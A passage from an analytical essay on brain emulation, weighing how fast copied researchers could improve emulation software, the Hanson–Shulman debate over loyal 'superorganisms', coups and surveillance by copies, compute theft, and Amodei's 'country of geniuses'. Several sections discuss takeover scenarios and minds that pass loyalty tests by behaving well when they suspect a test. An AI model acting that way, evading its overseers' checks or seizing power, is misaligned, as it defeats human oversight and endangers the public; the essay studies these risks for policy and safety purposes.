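| k | Copies at the start | First tenfold saving | Second | Third |
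|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 9 years | 90 years | 900 years |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 11 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| 1 | 100,000 | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 | 100,000 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 20 days | 9 days | 4 days |

### What extra hardware changes

Shulman thought the amount of hardware would determine whether the feedback led to rapid improvement. He wrote that steady doubling requires a particular relation between e and s, which differs for each value of h. Improvement would "slow to a crawl" with much less hardware, while ten times more would cause an "immediate explosion".

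His own equation does not support this. In the table, ten times the hardware divides every time by ten but doesn't change whether growth speeds up or slows down. The same is true for any relation between e and s, because h multiplies the whole right-hand side, so raising h only makes everything happen sooner. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals at every value of h.

The claim makes more sense as a claim about how soon emulation gets cheaper. With k at 0.5, the feedback weakens from the start, yet a project with a million copies still makes emulation ten times cheaper within a year. Rivals and governments would have far less time to respond than if the same saving took nine years.

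Hardware can also matter more if the equation includes living researchers, so that ds/dt = H + h·e(s). When copies do only 1% of the work, doubling their efficiency raises total research by 1%. This fits Shulman's remark that diminishing returns may absorb an improvement when the hardware base is small. Extra hardware brings forward the date when copies do most of the work, after which the original equation is a good approximation.

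Another problem is that the equation assumes the parallel exponent, λ, is 1, so it treats a million copies working for 18 days as equal to 5,000 people working for ten years. If λ is 0.6, the copies need about five months to match the 5,000 people's ten years.

### When one saving pays for the next

The idea production function allows for this loss. Let A be the number of emulations that one unit of hardware can run. A project that puts all its hardware into research has L = hA researchers, and so

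growth rate of A = (hA)^λ × A^(−β) = h^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises over time only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when accumulated research doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of research quadruples the number of copies, which is more than enough to double research again. When λ is 1, r equals Shulman's k.

Hardware still affects only the pace, and now affects it less. With λ at 0.6, ten times the hardware makes progress four times as fast. In the example with a million copies, the first tenfold saving would take two and a half years if r is 0.5, seven months if r is 1, and just under four months if r is 1.5.

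*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for AI systems that have taken over all AI research. The derivation depends on assuming that better software is equivalent to having proportionally more researchers, which the paper calls questionable when the software makes each system more capable. The assumption suits emulations better, because halving the cost of running an emulated scientist allows exactly twice as many copies on the same budget.

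Nobody can measure r for emulation software until some exists. The closest figures come from AI and computer chess.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI at a fixed level of ability | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
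| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their measures of research effort and results are very imperfect. They measured effort by counting the people who had published in a field, as Chan and colleagues explain. AI software also improved while computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

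Forethought's figure depends heavily on judgement. It began with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought doubled this because better training produces more capable systems, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. It reduced the result to 3 because experiments would get no extra computing power, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each larger generation of hardware. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 for the easy discoveries that people will have made by 2030, which left 1.2. Each adjustment changed r by more than 20%, and the final figure is only 20% above 1.

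The first adjustment doesn't apply to a cheaper copy of the same person. When Forethought counted only savings in running costs, it put r between 1 and 2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates making AI systems cheaper to run from extending the range of tasks they can do. In its model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI systems both get cheaper and learn the remaining tasks quickly enough. If they learn no new tasks, the ones left to humans limit the pace of research. If they don't get cheaper, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more work as they learn new tasks. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them.

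From the first day, copied researchers could do all the tasks that consist only of thinking, so they would need to meet only the first condition, which held in 56% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability, and neither is the 56%, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes cheaper to run.

### How quickly progress would accelerate

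The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues give an example using average estimates from Ho and Whitfill, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, by which time software quality has improved about 360-fold.

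A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate one another's work. Keeping the same r but reducing λ to 0.6 gives a β of 0.43. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times as fast, and software has to improve a millionfold in that time. Emulation software may not have that much room to improve.

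Forethought included a limit of this kind in a simulation of AI research. The simulation assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude and that r would fall steadily to zero as it did so. It also assumed an immediate speed-up of 2 to 32 times when AI systems replaced human researchers. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates took place within one year, and in about 20%, ten years of progress did.

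With Forethought's central values, r drops below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limit, so most of the gain comes from the initial jump rather than later acceleration. Forethought's jump also assumes that the AI systems think much faster than people. Copies running at human speed would get only the part of the jump that comes from greater numbers, which is 2.8-fold for a thirtyfold increase in numbers.

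### Why emulation software may behave differently

An emulation has to keep behaving like its original, which limits what programmers can remove. If simple neurons without detailed electrophysiology turned out to be good enough, the AI chips of 2026 could run 1,300 to 4,000 emulations instead of five, a gain of 260 to 800 times. Storing each synapse in four bits instead of 32 might give another factor of eight.

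After that, the program would still have to keep track of hundreds of trillions of synapses. The total saving would be about three and a half orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's 6 to 16 for AI. If r started at 1.2 and fell steadily to zero over that range, progress would stop accelerating once emulation was about four times cheaper. The total saving would be larger if the first emulation also modelled the brain's chemistry and the chemistry proved unnecessary.

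Testing may be easier for emulations than for AI in one respect. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how well extra thinking can replace computing power. If it is a poor replacement, a fixed stock of computers limits useful research. This limit could be low for AI if the important experiments have to grow along with the largest models. An operator tests a shortcut in emulation software by running an emulation that uses it, so each saving in computing power also reduces the computing power needed for the next test.

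The harder problem is the time needed to test shortcuts. A shortcut might leave a copy able to talk and work normally but slowly damage its memory or mood. If an operator watched each new version for six months at human speed, testing twenty versions in succession would take ten years. With more copies, operators could test more shortcuts in parallel, but shortcuts that are harmless separately might do harm together, so the combination would need its own trial. Operators could release versions sooner, but they might then find the same fault in a million copies.

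### Hanson's case for a slower and more widely shared gain

Hanson expected a few key insights to bring large early savings. He thought the easy savings would run out quickly and most later gains would come from many small improvements.

His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. The team introduced the mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A million copies would be a large community, though a less varied one than Hanson had in mind. Engelbart's tools also had no effect until people used them, whereas each saving in emulation software creates more researchers directly.

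Hanson also denied that the first project to make cheap emulations would have any special advantage in improving them. Yudkowsky had argued that whoever runs the cheapest copies gets the cheapest research. Hanson replied that this ignores opportunity cost, the income an owner gives up by using something instead of renting it out. Suppose a copy costs $50,000 a year to run and other companies would pay $200,000 a year for its work. An owner who assigns the copy to research gives up that $200,000, which is what a rival would pay for the same researcher. The owner is $150,000 a year richer for each copy, but can't buy progress any more cheaply than another rich investor can. James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

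Shulman answered that rivals could not hire such researchers at any price while only one project knew how to run them cheaply. Selling the technology would risk revealing the secret and losing most of the profit. In the meantime, the project could earn money by having its copies write books, music and computer games and selling them online without saying who had made them.

Hanson's argument is sound if there is an open market for copies. But a project that hides its copies can sell only some kinds of work, such as novels, and a million copies writing novels would soon drive down the price. The project would then give up an income much closer to $50,000 than to $200,000 by assigning another copy to research.

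How long the secret lasts therefore matters a great deal. Hanson thought there were few workable approaches to emulation and that rivals would learn about one another's progress, so the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead. Shulman pointed out that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He said the Manhattan Project's secrets were hard to keep from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism.

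Even one year could be a long lead. In the example with a million copies and λ at 0.6, a year of research cuts the hardware needed per emulation by a factor of almost four if r is 0.5, and by a factor of 55 if r is 1. A rival a year behind would get far fewer researchers from the same hardware. This calculation assumes that all the copies work on emulation software and that savings of that size are possible.

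Leaks would reduce the leader's advantage without ending the feedback. The growth equation can describe a whole industry as well as a single project, with h as the hardware that all companies devote to emulation research. If the companies learn from one another, they duplicate less work, so the industry progresses faster.

### How much programmers could save without understanding the brain

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulation even a thousand times cheaper without understanding how the brain works. He compared that to making a whole-bird emulation far more efficient without knowing how the bird works. He thought people who understood the software that well could also improve the minds it runs, so Hanson's world of cheaper but otherwise ordinary people would not last.

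Hanson replied that he meant savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably include far more detail than it needed. The hardware estimates partly support him. Programmers could replace detailed neurons with simple ones by trial and error, checking only whether the person stayed the same, without understanding how a chemist's brain solves problems.

Trial and error would stop working once the unnecessary detail was gone. To run a chemist on much less memory than the synapses require, programmers would have to find out what groups of synapses do and replace them with something more compact. Yudkowsky's argument applies from that point on. The feedback could therefore end after making emulation a few thousand times cheaper, or it could continue by producing minds that are no longer copies of anyone.

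### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

One of Thorstad's examples shows the danger of extrapolating an equation with k above 1. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

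Thorstad accepts that the first improvements to emulations might come quickly, for example from simplifying how neurons are represented. But he sees no reason to think they would be large enough or continue long enough to produce a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom also expected diminishing returns. The limited room for savings in emulation software supports his view.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites computer chips, where the research needed to maintain the same rate of progress rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

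But the chip figures do not show that feedback would fail. Chips that doubled in capacity every two years would have improved about three-million-fold over that period, or more than 21 doublings. An 18-fold increase in research is about four doublings, so r was roughly 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but each doubling of research still produced far more than one doubling of capacity. This r is too high to apply to copied researchers because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the increase in research included equipment as well as people, while copying adds only people.

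Thorstad's other reasons apply to copying to varying degrees. He says exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. That is a good reason to doubt that more hardware makes a mind proportionally more intelligent, but a clan needs only more minds, so the limit comes from λ.

His argument about bottlenecks is more damaging. By Amdahl's law, the steps the copies can't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get, and the six-month trials of new emulation software could easily be one of those steps.

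### Building a different kind of mind

Copied researchers could use what they had learned to design de novo AI instead of continuing to improve emulation, and they might do so because emulation had become hard to improve. A low r for emulation software therefore does not firmly limit what they could eventually produce.

Shulman raised this possibility in reply to Hanson, who had said his experience in AI led him to expect very hard problems. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying the subject for a hundred years, then splitting into a million copies that each think a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether the copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI in a month, and added that they could experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work.

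The copies in this example would achieve so much mainly because of their speed. In a month, they would do about 83 million researcher-years of work, which would take a million copies 83 years at human speed. The experiments would help at any speed, because an experimenter could change one part of an emulated brain, watch what happened, restore the saved state and try again, which nobody can do with a living brain. The copies would also face an ethical problem, since the subject of each experiment would be a person, and perhaps one of the copies themselves.

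Copied researchers would enter a world with other advanced machine intelligence, which Hanson deliberately left out of the world he described in 2008. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. They estimate that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than present systems. All the world's AI chips could run only a few thousand of even the simplest emulations.

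Emulations would therefore do the work that AI systems still did badly, which could be important. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only humans can do limit research however cheap AI becomes, and the limit rises in proportion to the number of human researchers. Copying people who are good at those tasks would raise the limit. A hundred times as many such people would allow up to a hundred times as much research, before any losses from duplicated work.

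The copies might then put themselves out of work. Anna Salamon, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that emulation would be temporary. If the copies taught AI systems to do the last human tasks on less hardware, their owner would have the same reason to shut them down that Google had for evicting the Alices.

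## What thousands of matched minds could do outside research

An owner of copied people could also have them govern, spy, campaign or fight. Organisations that do this work suffer when their members steal, leak secrets or pursue their own aims, and rulers can rarely find enough people who won't. With copying, finding one trustworthy person might be enough. In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman argued that this could allow groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims to become powerful political actors.

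### From one loyal person to an army

Shulman had described the process two years earlier, in comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. A leading state develops emulation and scans only people who are able, expert and loyal. Before giving the copies any power, it tests them in ways that nobody could test a living official. Its staff can stage a bribe or a mutiny, watch what a copy does, and examine its software for signs of disloyalty. They can push a copy until it breaks, because they still have its saved state. The state then appoints the copies and keeps restoring them from old data so that their views can't drift.

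The testing would be cheap compared with running the clan. If the staff stage 1,000 different temptations and no copy gives in, they can be 95% confident that copies would give in to fewer than three such temptations in 1,000. If a million copies each face one temptation a year, that still allows up to 3,000 betrayals. Reducing the limit to one betrayal a year would take about three million different tests. If each test takes a day and a copy costs $200,000 a year, the tests would cost $1.6 billion, less than 1% of the annual cost of running a million copies. The tests would have to be different because identical copies would mostly respond to the same test in the same way.

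But an able copy would know that the state stages such situations, so a disloyal one could behave well whenever it suspected a test. Examining its software would reveal the disloyalty only if somebody understood how a brain stores loyalty, and people could emulate a brain without knowing that. A rival that stole one copy could also use the same method, trying thousands of arguments, threats and lies on it until one worked, then using that one on the whole clan.

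An army of copies would also respond differently to an unlawful order. Suppose a president orders 1,000 officers to arrest the legislature, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If the officers are different people, about 200 will refuse, which may be enough to stop the coup. If they are fresh copies of one saved state, probably all or none will refuse, and the president can find out which in advance by staging the order for one of them. Shulman accepted that a uniform police force could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

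He imagined that such a state might assign a copy to watch each resident. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for every 180 residents. At $200,000 a year per copy, watching ten million people this way would cost $2 trillion a year, so a state couldn't afford it until emulation was much cheaper.

A diplomat restored from a saved state would forget a year of negotiations, but forgetting would be an advantage for treaty inspectors, because states often refuse inspections that might reveal military secrets. Shulman proposed joint teams with copies from each country's clan, running inside a program whose code everyone could read. The inspectors would all see the same sensor data, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide secret information in them. After the inspection,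 the team would return to its earlier saved states and remember nothing it had seen. A few hundred copies might be enough, but the countries would still need hardware that the host could not tamper with.

Shulman thought many superorganisms could join such arrangements and eventually form a single world authority. This would reduce the danger of unlimited competition between emulations but increase the danger of an authority with bad values ruling permanently.

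Superorganisms might also fight wars that other states would avoid. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but members of a superorganism would regard the loss as routine because the survivors could start new copies after rebuilding the hardware. Nuclear threats would therefore deter such a country less. However, the example works only if nearly the whole population is emulations or the country's rulers don't care about its biological humans, who couldn't be restored from saved copies.

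### Would shared values be enough?

In the Overcoming Bias post that criticised reliance on a single saved state, Hanson also argued that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Suppose two copies of a general each defend a different city, and both want to save as many lives as possible. Each sees the danger to their own city most clearly and asks for the only reserve division. They have the same values but different information, so they still need a commander and a way to settle disputes.

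Hanson also doubted that a large organisation could easily keep its members' values alike. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than members of a family do, and a company is more united than a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful, he would expect to see more of it on a large scale. He added that evolution and culture have already made people good at loyal teamwork, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

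This evidence is weaker against a clan that keeps restoring its members, because nations can't return their citizens to the views they held last year. The main drawback of Shulman's method is that preventing drift in the copies' values also makes them lose what they have learned. That loss would matter little for guards but a lot for ministers, who have the most power to betray the state.

Hanson also objected that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman expected from self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The copy would need to accept the deal peacefully, which requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. The clan would need property rights anyway to protect itself from theft by other clans, so applying the same rules among its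 own members would take little extra effort.

This argument works well for business, where courts can enforce the contract, but less well for a coup or a war, where the people involved are fighting over who controls the courts. Shulman's claim was partly about such cases, where people can't coordinate through the law.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or "ideologues fragment into factions". Political factions are better evidence than twins, because people who agree on nearly everything often split over tactics or leadership. Shulman replied that the copies would know a split could lead to ruinous competition, so they could vote on disputed questions and force the losers to comply. That is plausible, but the clan would then depend on institutions as well as shared values, which is close to Hanson's point.

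A reader of Hanson's post observed that what people value matters more than whether they all share the same values. A thousand copies who all put the individual first would make a worse superorganism than a thousand different people who all put a chain of command above their own lives. Many armies already come close to this in wartime, so copying adds most where a ruler cannot otherwise find or train enough such people.

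Hanson concluded that emulations might support somewhat larger organisations than people do, but not ones the size of a civilisation. He seems right that shared values alone wouldn't unite a world government. But a clan that controlled one country's army and police would need far less unity than a world government would, and Shulman's methods might provide it.

### How long a lead would last

Even a perfectly united clan would have limited power over other countries if those countries soon had clans too. Hanson thought that the leading nation might at most dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Shulman described a state that extended its control over the whole planet, but his state ran some copies thousands or millions of times faster than people. Copies at human speed would need a lead of years to gain the same control.

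The Manhattan Project provides some evidence about how long such a lead could last. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, even though Soviet spies had obtained much of the American design. The spying shortened the lead, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

Once its secrets leaked, emulation might spread faster than nuclear weapons did. If a saved state is as large as the memory of the simplest emulation, 1 to 3 petabytes, a spy could copy it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in nine days to four weeks. The thief would then have an expert who could work for them, or at least a brain to study. Running that expert would take tens of thousands of AI chips, but a rival with large data centres would already have them. Plentiful spare hardware when emulation arrives therefore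 helps the leader run many copies and helps a thief catch up.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests a way to keep an advantage after the basic method has spread. If general machine intelligence becomes an input to thousands of products, as in the post's scenario, a government can keep particular military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Similarly, every country might know how to run emulations while only one knows that its rival's chief negotiator is a copy of someone it has already studied.

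The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, though the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking first, as James Miller pointed out in the debate. This seems to support Hanson, who thought war was becoming rare and that people should plan for peace, but it doesn't test Shulman's claim well. That claim concerned states that can disarm everyone else safely, and the United States had few bombs in the 1940s and no safe way to disarm a country of that size.

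Hanson objected to treating emulation as a weapon. He thought countries would adopt it as they would any technology that lowers costs, and called it "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war". Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it in private hands, because it could put most people out of work and upset the military balance. Miller expected both countries to prefer careful development, but thought each would still take great risks to win.

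A government can also start a race because it fears that a rival has already started. Scientists urged the United States to build the atomic bomb because they thought Germany might get there first, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. If governments believed Shulman's account of what a lead would bring, they might race even when no rival was close. Treaties with inspections would reduce this danger, and Shulman preferred them to trusting whoever was ahead.

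### If attackers can steal computers

Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risk of conflict depends on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal, because a group could then gain an army of copies without buying any hardware.

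This danger would probably grow as emulation became cheaper. The first emulations would need tens of thousands of chips close together, so a thief would have to take over a large data centre, and its customers would notice. Once a copy needed only about 11 chips, at which point running it would cost the same as a researcher's wage, a thief could hide it in a small part of a data centre. Thousands of such thefts could provide enough chips to run a large clan.

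Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, when slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure whether scanning should come before a full understanding of the brain. That order might be safer because more emulations would exist at the start, and if these came from many originals, no single clan would have such a large advantage.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software because they think good security may be possible. In their view, if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the methods would make emulation safer, presumably because no project could get far ahead. Publishing might be more dangerous if computers are deeply insecure, since anyone who could steal enough computing power could run a clan.

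### A country of geniuses

AI raises a similar question without brain scanning. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* asked readers to imagine advising a government when a country of 50 million such geniuses appears. The adviser would have to ask what the country wanted, whether terrorists could use its citizens, and whether a dictator or a company already controlled it. Amodei thought an honest report might call it the most serious national security threat in a century. He compared a country without similar AI to mice at war with humans.

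Amodei's account of dictatorship closely matches Shulman's. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people will be. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove that restraint. Copied people keep a conscience, so their owner would have to select against it, whereas an AI developer may be able to train a system to obey.

Selecting a person to copy has one advantage over training an AI, which is that the state can examine decades of the person's behaviour. Amodei describes training an AI as more like growing something than building it, and warns that bad behaviour may not appear during tests because AI systems act differently in different circumstances. Bad behaviour may also stay hidden in copies that recognise a test, but psychologists know much more about people than anyone knows about AI.

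Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries. Advanced AI might find their submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also be taken over through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. Copied experts could attempt all of this, though finding submarines would also take sensors and ships.

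The answer to Eckersley and Sandberg's question depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, which Amodei also discusses. In January 2026 he was more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Copied people would therefore arrive in a world where AI already does much of the attacking and defending.

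The later essay divides 100 million geniuses into groups of ten million for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Amodei suggests that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison holds only if the leader can turn three years of better thinking into better weapons. His 2024 essay gives a reason to doubt this, since an air force out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Ten million experts on drone manufacture would also have to wait for factories, though Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around such limits over time.

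He wants democracies to keep advanced chips from China and build a lead. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply, supports the export controls but argues that treating the situation so aggressively as a contest won't lead to good outcomes. Hanson made much the same complaint about Shulman in 2008.

### What grows with numbers

Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, argues that a bad person who copied themselves would not become more dangerous. It says that a hundred clones would understand nuclear physics no better than the original did, and that running them would be expensive. This objection is fair for problems that need one good idea, but a hundred clones could still do work that needs many people, such as watching a hundred others.

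| Work | What more copies add | What more copies can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | More messages read and people watched | An informant inside a rival government |
| Cyber operations | More programs searched for flaws | A way into machines that have no network connection |
| Persuasion | More conversations at once | The listener's trust |
| Planning | More plans tried in war games | Knowledge of what a rival has decided |
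| Administration | More cases handled, with less corruption | The public's cooperation |
| Fighting | More pilots, commanders and designers | Factories, weapons and control of territory |

Attackers and defenders in cyber operations both gain a lot from extra copies, because copies can search different programs without waiting for one another. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attackers find 50 of them. If the defenders have independently found and fixed half of the 100, about 25 of the attackers' discoveries will still work. If extra copies help the defenders fix 90, about five will. Since the attackers may need only one working flaw, extra copies protect the defenders only if they fix nearly all the flaws.

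Persuasion is also easy to split among copies. A thousand copies who each talked to people for 2,000 hours a year could hold two million hour-long conversations, and they could learn from one another which arguments work. Yet the tenth conversation with the same voter would probably achieve less than the first, and people might stop listening once they discovered that the same person was speaking to everyone.

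Planning gains least from mass copying, because a ruler can follow only one strategy at a time, and copies playing the enemy in war games would share the strategist's blind spots.

A government might need only a small number of copies to change who holds power. An American president appoints about 4,000 people, which is roughly the largest number of simple emulations that all the AI hardware of 2026 could run. But at today's prices each copy would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so a ruler would use copies only in the posts where betrayal would do the most damage.

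Even a small number of copies could weaken accountability. The Indian think tank ORF (2026) warns that when identical minds run on many systems, it becomes harder to establish who made a decision. It also expects their faster decisions to increase the risk of escalation. If a copy of a general ordered an attack, the victim might not know whether the state had approved it or the copy had acted alone.

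Military power would still depend on physical things. A clan can design a drone in a data centre, but somebody has to mine the metals, build the factory and deliver the finished weapons. The data centres need territory, electricity and cooling too. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if emulations lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could destroy all of them. Saved states kept elsewhere would survive, but they couldn't run until there was new hardware.

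A clan would also need cooperation from living people. Technicians could refuse to repair the machines, and taxpayers could refuse to pay for them. In Shulman's scenario, the state deals with resistance by giving copies control of military robots and automated vehicles, but it would have to build these first. Until then, the copies would have to persuade, pay or frighten human soldiers and workers into helping them.

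## Does copying alone remove the safety margin?

People have some chance of stopping a clan of copies as long as it depends on living technicians and taxpayers. The hope in starting with human-level minds is that people would notice trouble early enough to stop it. That hope depends on people having time to react, on the new minds being weak compared with humanity, and on their being familiar, since every emulation would have human motives and limits. Copying could remove one of these conditions and leave another almost intact.

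### Time to react

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* describes a hard takeoff as an AI becoming a dominant power before people have time to react properly. The same test applies to a clan. Suppose copies with a talent multiplier, q, of 5.7 replace all 10,000 average researchers in a field, and a tenth of research time can't be shortened. The speed-up can then be calculated in four steps.

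1. Ten thousand copies do the work of 57,000 average researchers, so research input rises 5.7-fold.
2. If the parallel exponent, λ, is 0.4, everything except the waiting goes 5.7^0.4, or 2.0, times as fast. If λ is 0.7, it goes 3.4 times as fast.
3. A project that used to take ten months had one month of waiting and nine months of other work. The nine months shrink to 4.5 or 2.7, so the project takes 5.5 or 3.7 months. Progress is 1.8 or 2.7 times as fast.
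4. With a million copies, input rises 570-fold, and the nine months shrink to three weeks or three days. The month of waiting remains, so progress is about 6 or 9 times as fast.

The assumption about waiting matters more as the number of copies rises.

| Share of time that can't be shortened | 10,000 copies, λ = 0.4 | 10,000 copies, λ = 0.7 | A million copies, λ = 0.4 | A million copies, λ = 0.7 |
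|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.4 | 13 | 85 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and start enforcing it. If a tenth of research time can't be shortened by adding copies, 10,000 copies would make about five to eight years' worth of progress at the old pace in those three years, and a competent regulator might cope with that. A million copies would make 18 to 27 years' worth, and the law would probably be out of date before it took effect. In a field that needs no experiments, such as codebreaking, a million copies could make 250 years' worth if λ is 0.7.

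These figures assume that all the copies work in one field. If an operator spread a million copies over a hundred fields of this size, each field would get 10,000 and speed up by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.7. The time people have to react would therefore shrink first in whatever field the operator cared about most. If λ is only 0.2, which the evidence doesn't rule out, even a million copies in one field would speed it up less than threefold.

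When researchers are copied in large numbers, their talent has surprisingly little effect on the field's speed. A million copies of an average researcher would make the field 4 to 7 times as fast, compared with 6 to 9 times for copies of the best. A rule that allowed mass copying but banned copying exceptional people would do little to slow the field.

Feedback would increase the speed-up by a larger proportion if the field started with fewer copies. Suppose a second group of the same size works on emulation software and makes copies ten times cheaper, so the field can have ten times as many. The speed-up from 10,000 copies would rise from 1.8 to 3.6 if λ is 0.4, and from 2.7 to 6.5 if λ is 0.7. The speed-up from a million copies would rise only from 5.8 to 7.8 if λ is 0.4, and from 9.0 to 9.8 if λ is 0.7, because waiting for experiments keeps it below ten.

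A small group would also take longer to make the saving. With λ at 0.6 and returns just high enough for steady exponential growth, 10,000 copies with a q of 5.7 would need about three years, while a million such copies would need two to three months. (The earlier example gave seven months because each copy counted as one average researcher.) Long trials of new software would delay both groups. Feedback could therefore make a manageable start dangerous, but people would probably have a few years to notice.

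### How suddenly copying could begin

Time to react also includes any warning before the first copy starts. Bostrom expects emulation to give more warning than AI, because engineers must first build scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed models of neurons, while a breakthrough in AI might need only an idea.

Katja Grace, who wrote the reading-group guides to Bostrom's book, expects a more abrupt start. In a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, she said that technology almost always improves smoothly, but suggested that emulation could be an exception because researchers would be "stealing" the brain's design. She compared this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation kept in a locked building nearby. Lock-picking tools might improve gradually for decades without producing any nanotechnology, until somebody got the door open. *Superintelligence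 27* gives this as a reason to doubt that a transition through emulation would be slower than one through AI.

A reader gave the example of Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed that breaking it would require trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Within a year of its publication, someone had broken it in about 2¹⁰, or a thousand, steps. Reductions this large are common for new ciphers but rare for those that experts have studied for years, and brains are more like the well-studied ones.

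Another commenter thought the theft would be less complete than Grace's comparison implies, because long before anyone could copy a whole brain, researchers would use what they had learned about it to improve AI or make brain models cheaper. The commenter still considered emulation unusually likely to produce a big jump in abilities, but thought emulation was less likely to happen because AI that borrowed ideas from the brain might be developed first.

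Bostrom and Grace could both be right. People might watch scanning improve for twenty years and still get no useful work from an emulation until the final months, because an emulated mouse can't do part of a chemist's job. They would have time to draft laws, but not to learn from small accidents which laws are needed. A trial with a few copies would help most, but the owner would probably skip it if hardware for a million were already available.

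### Weak one at a time

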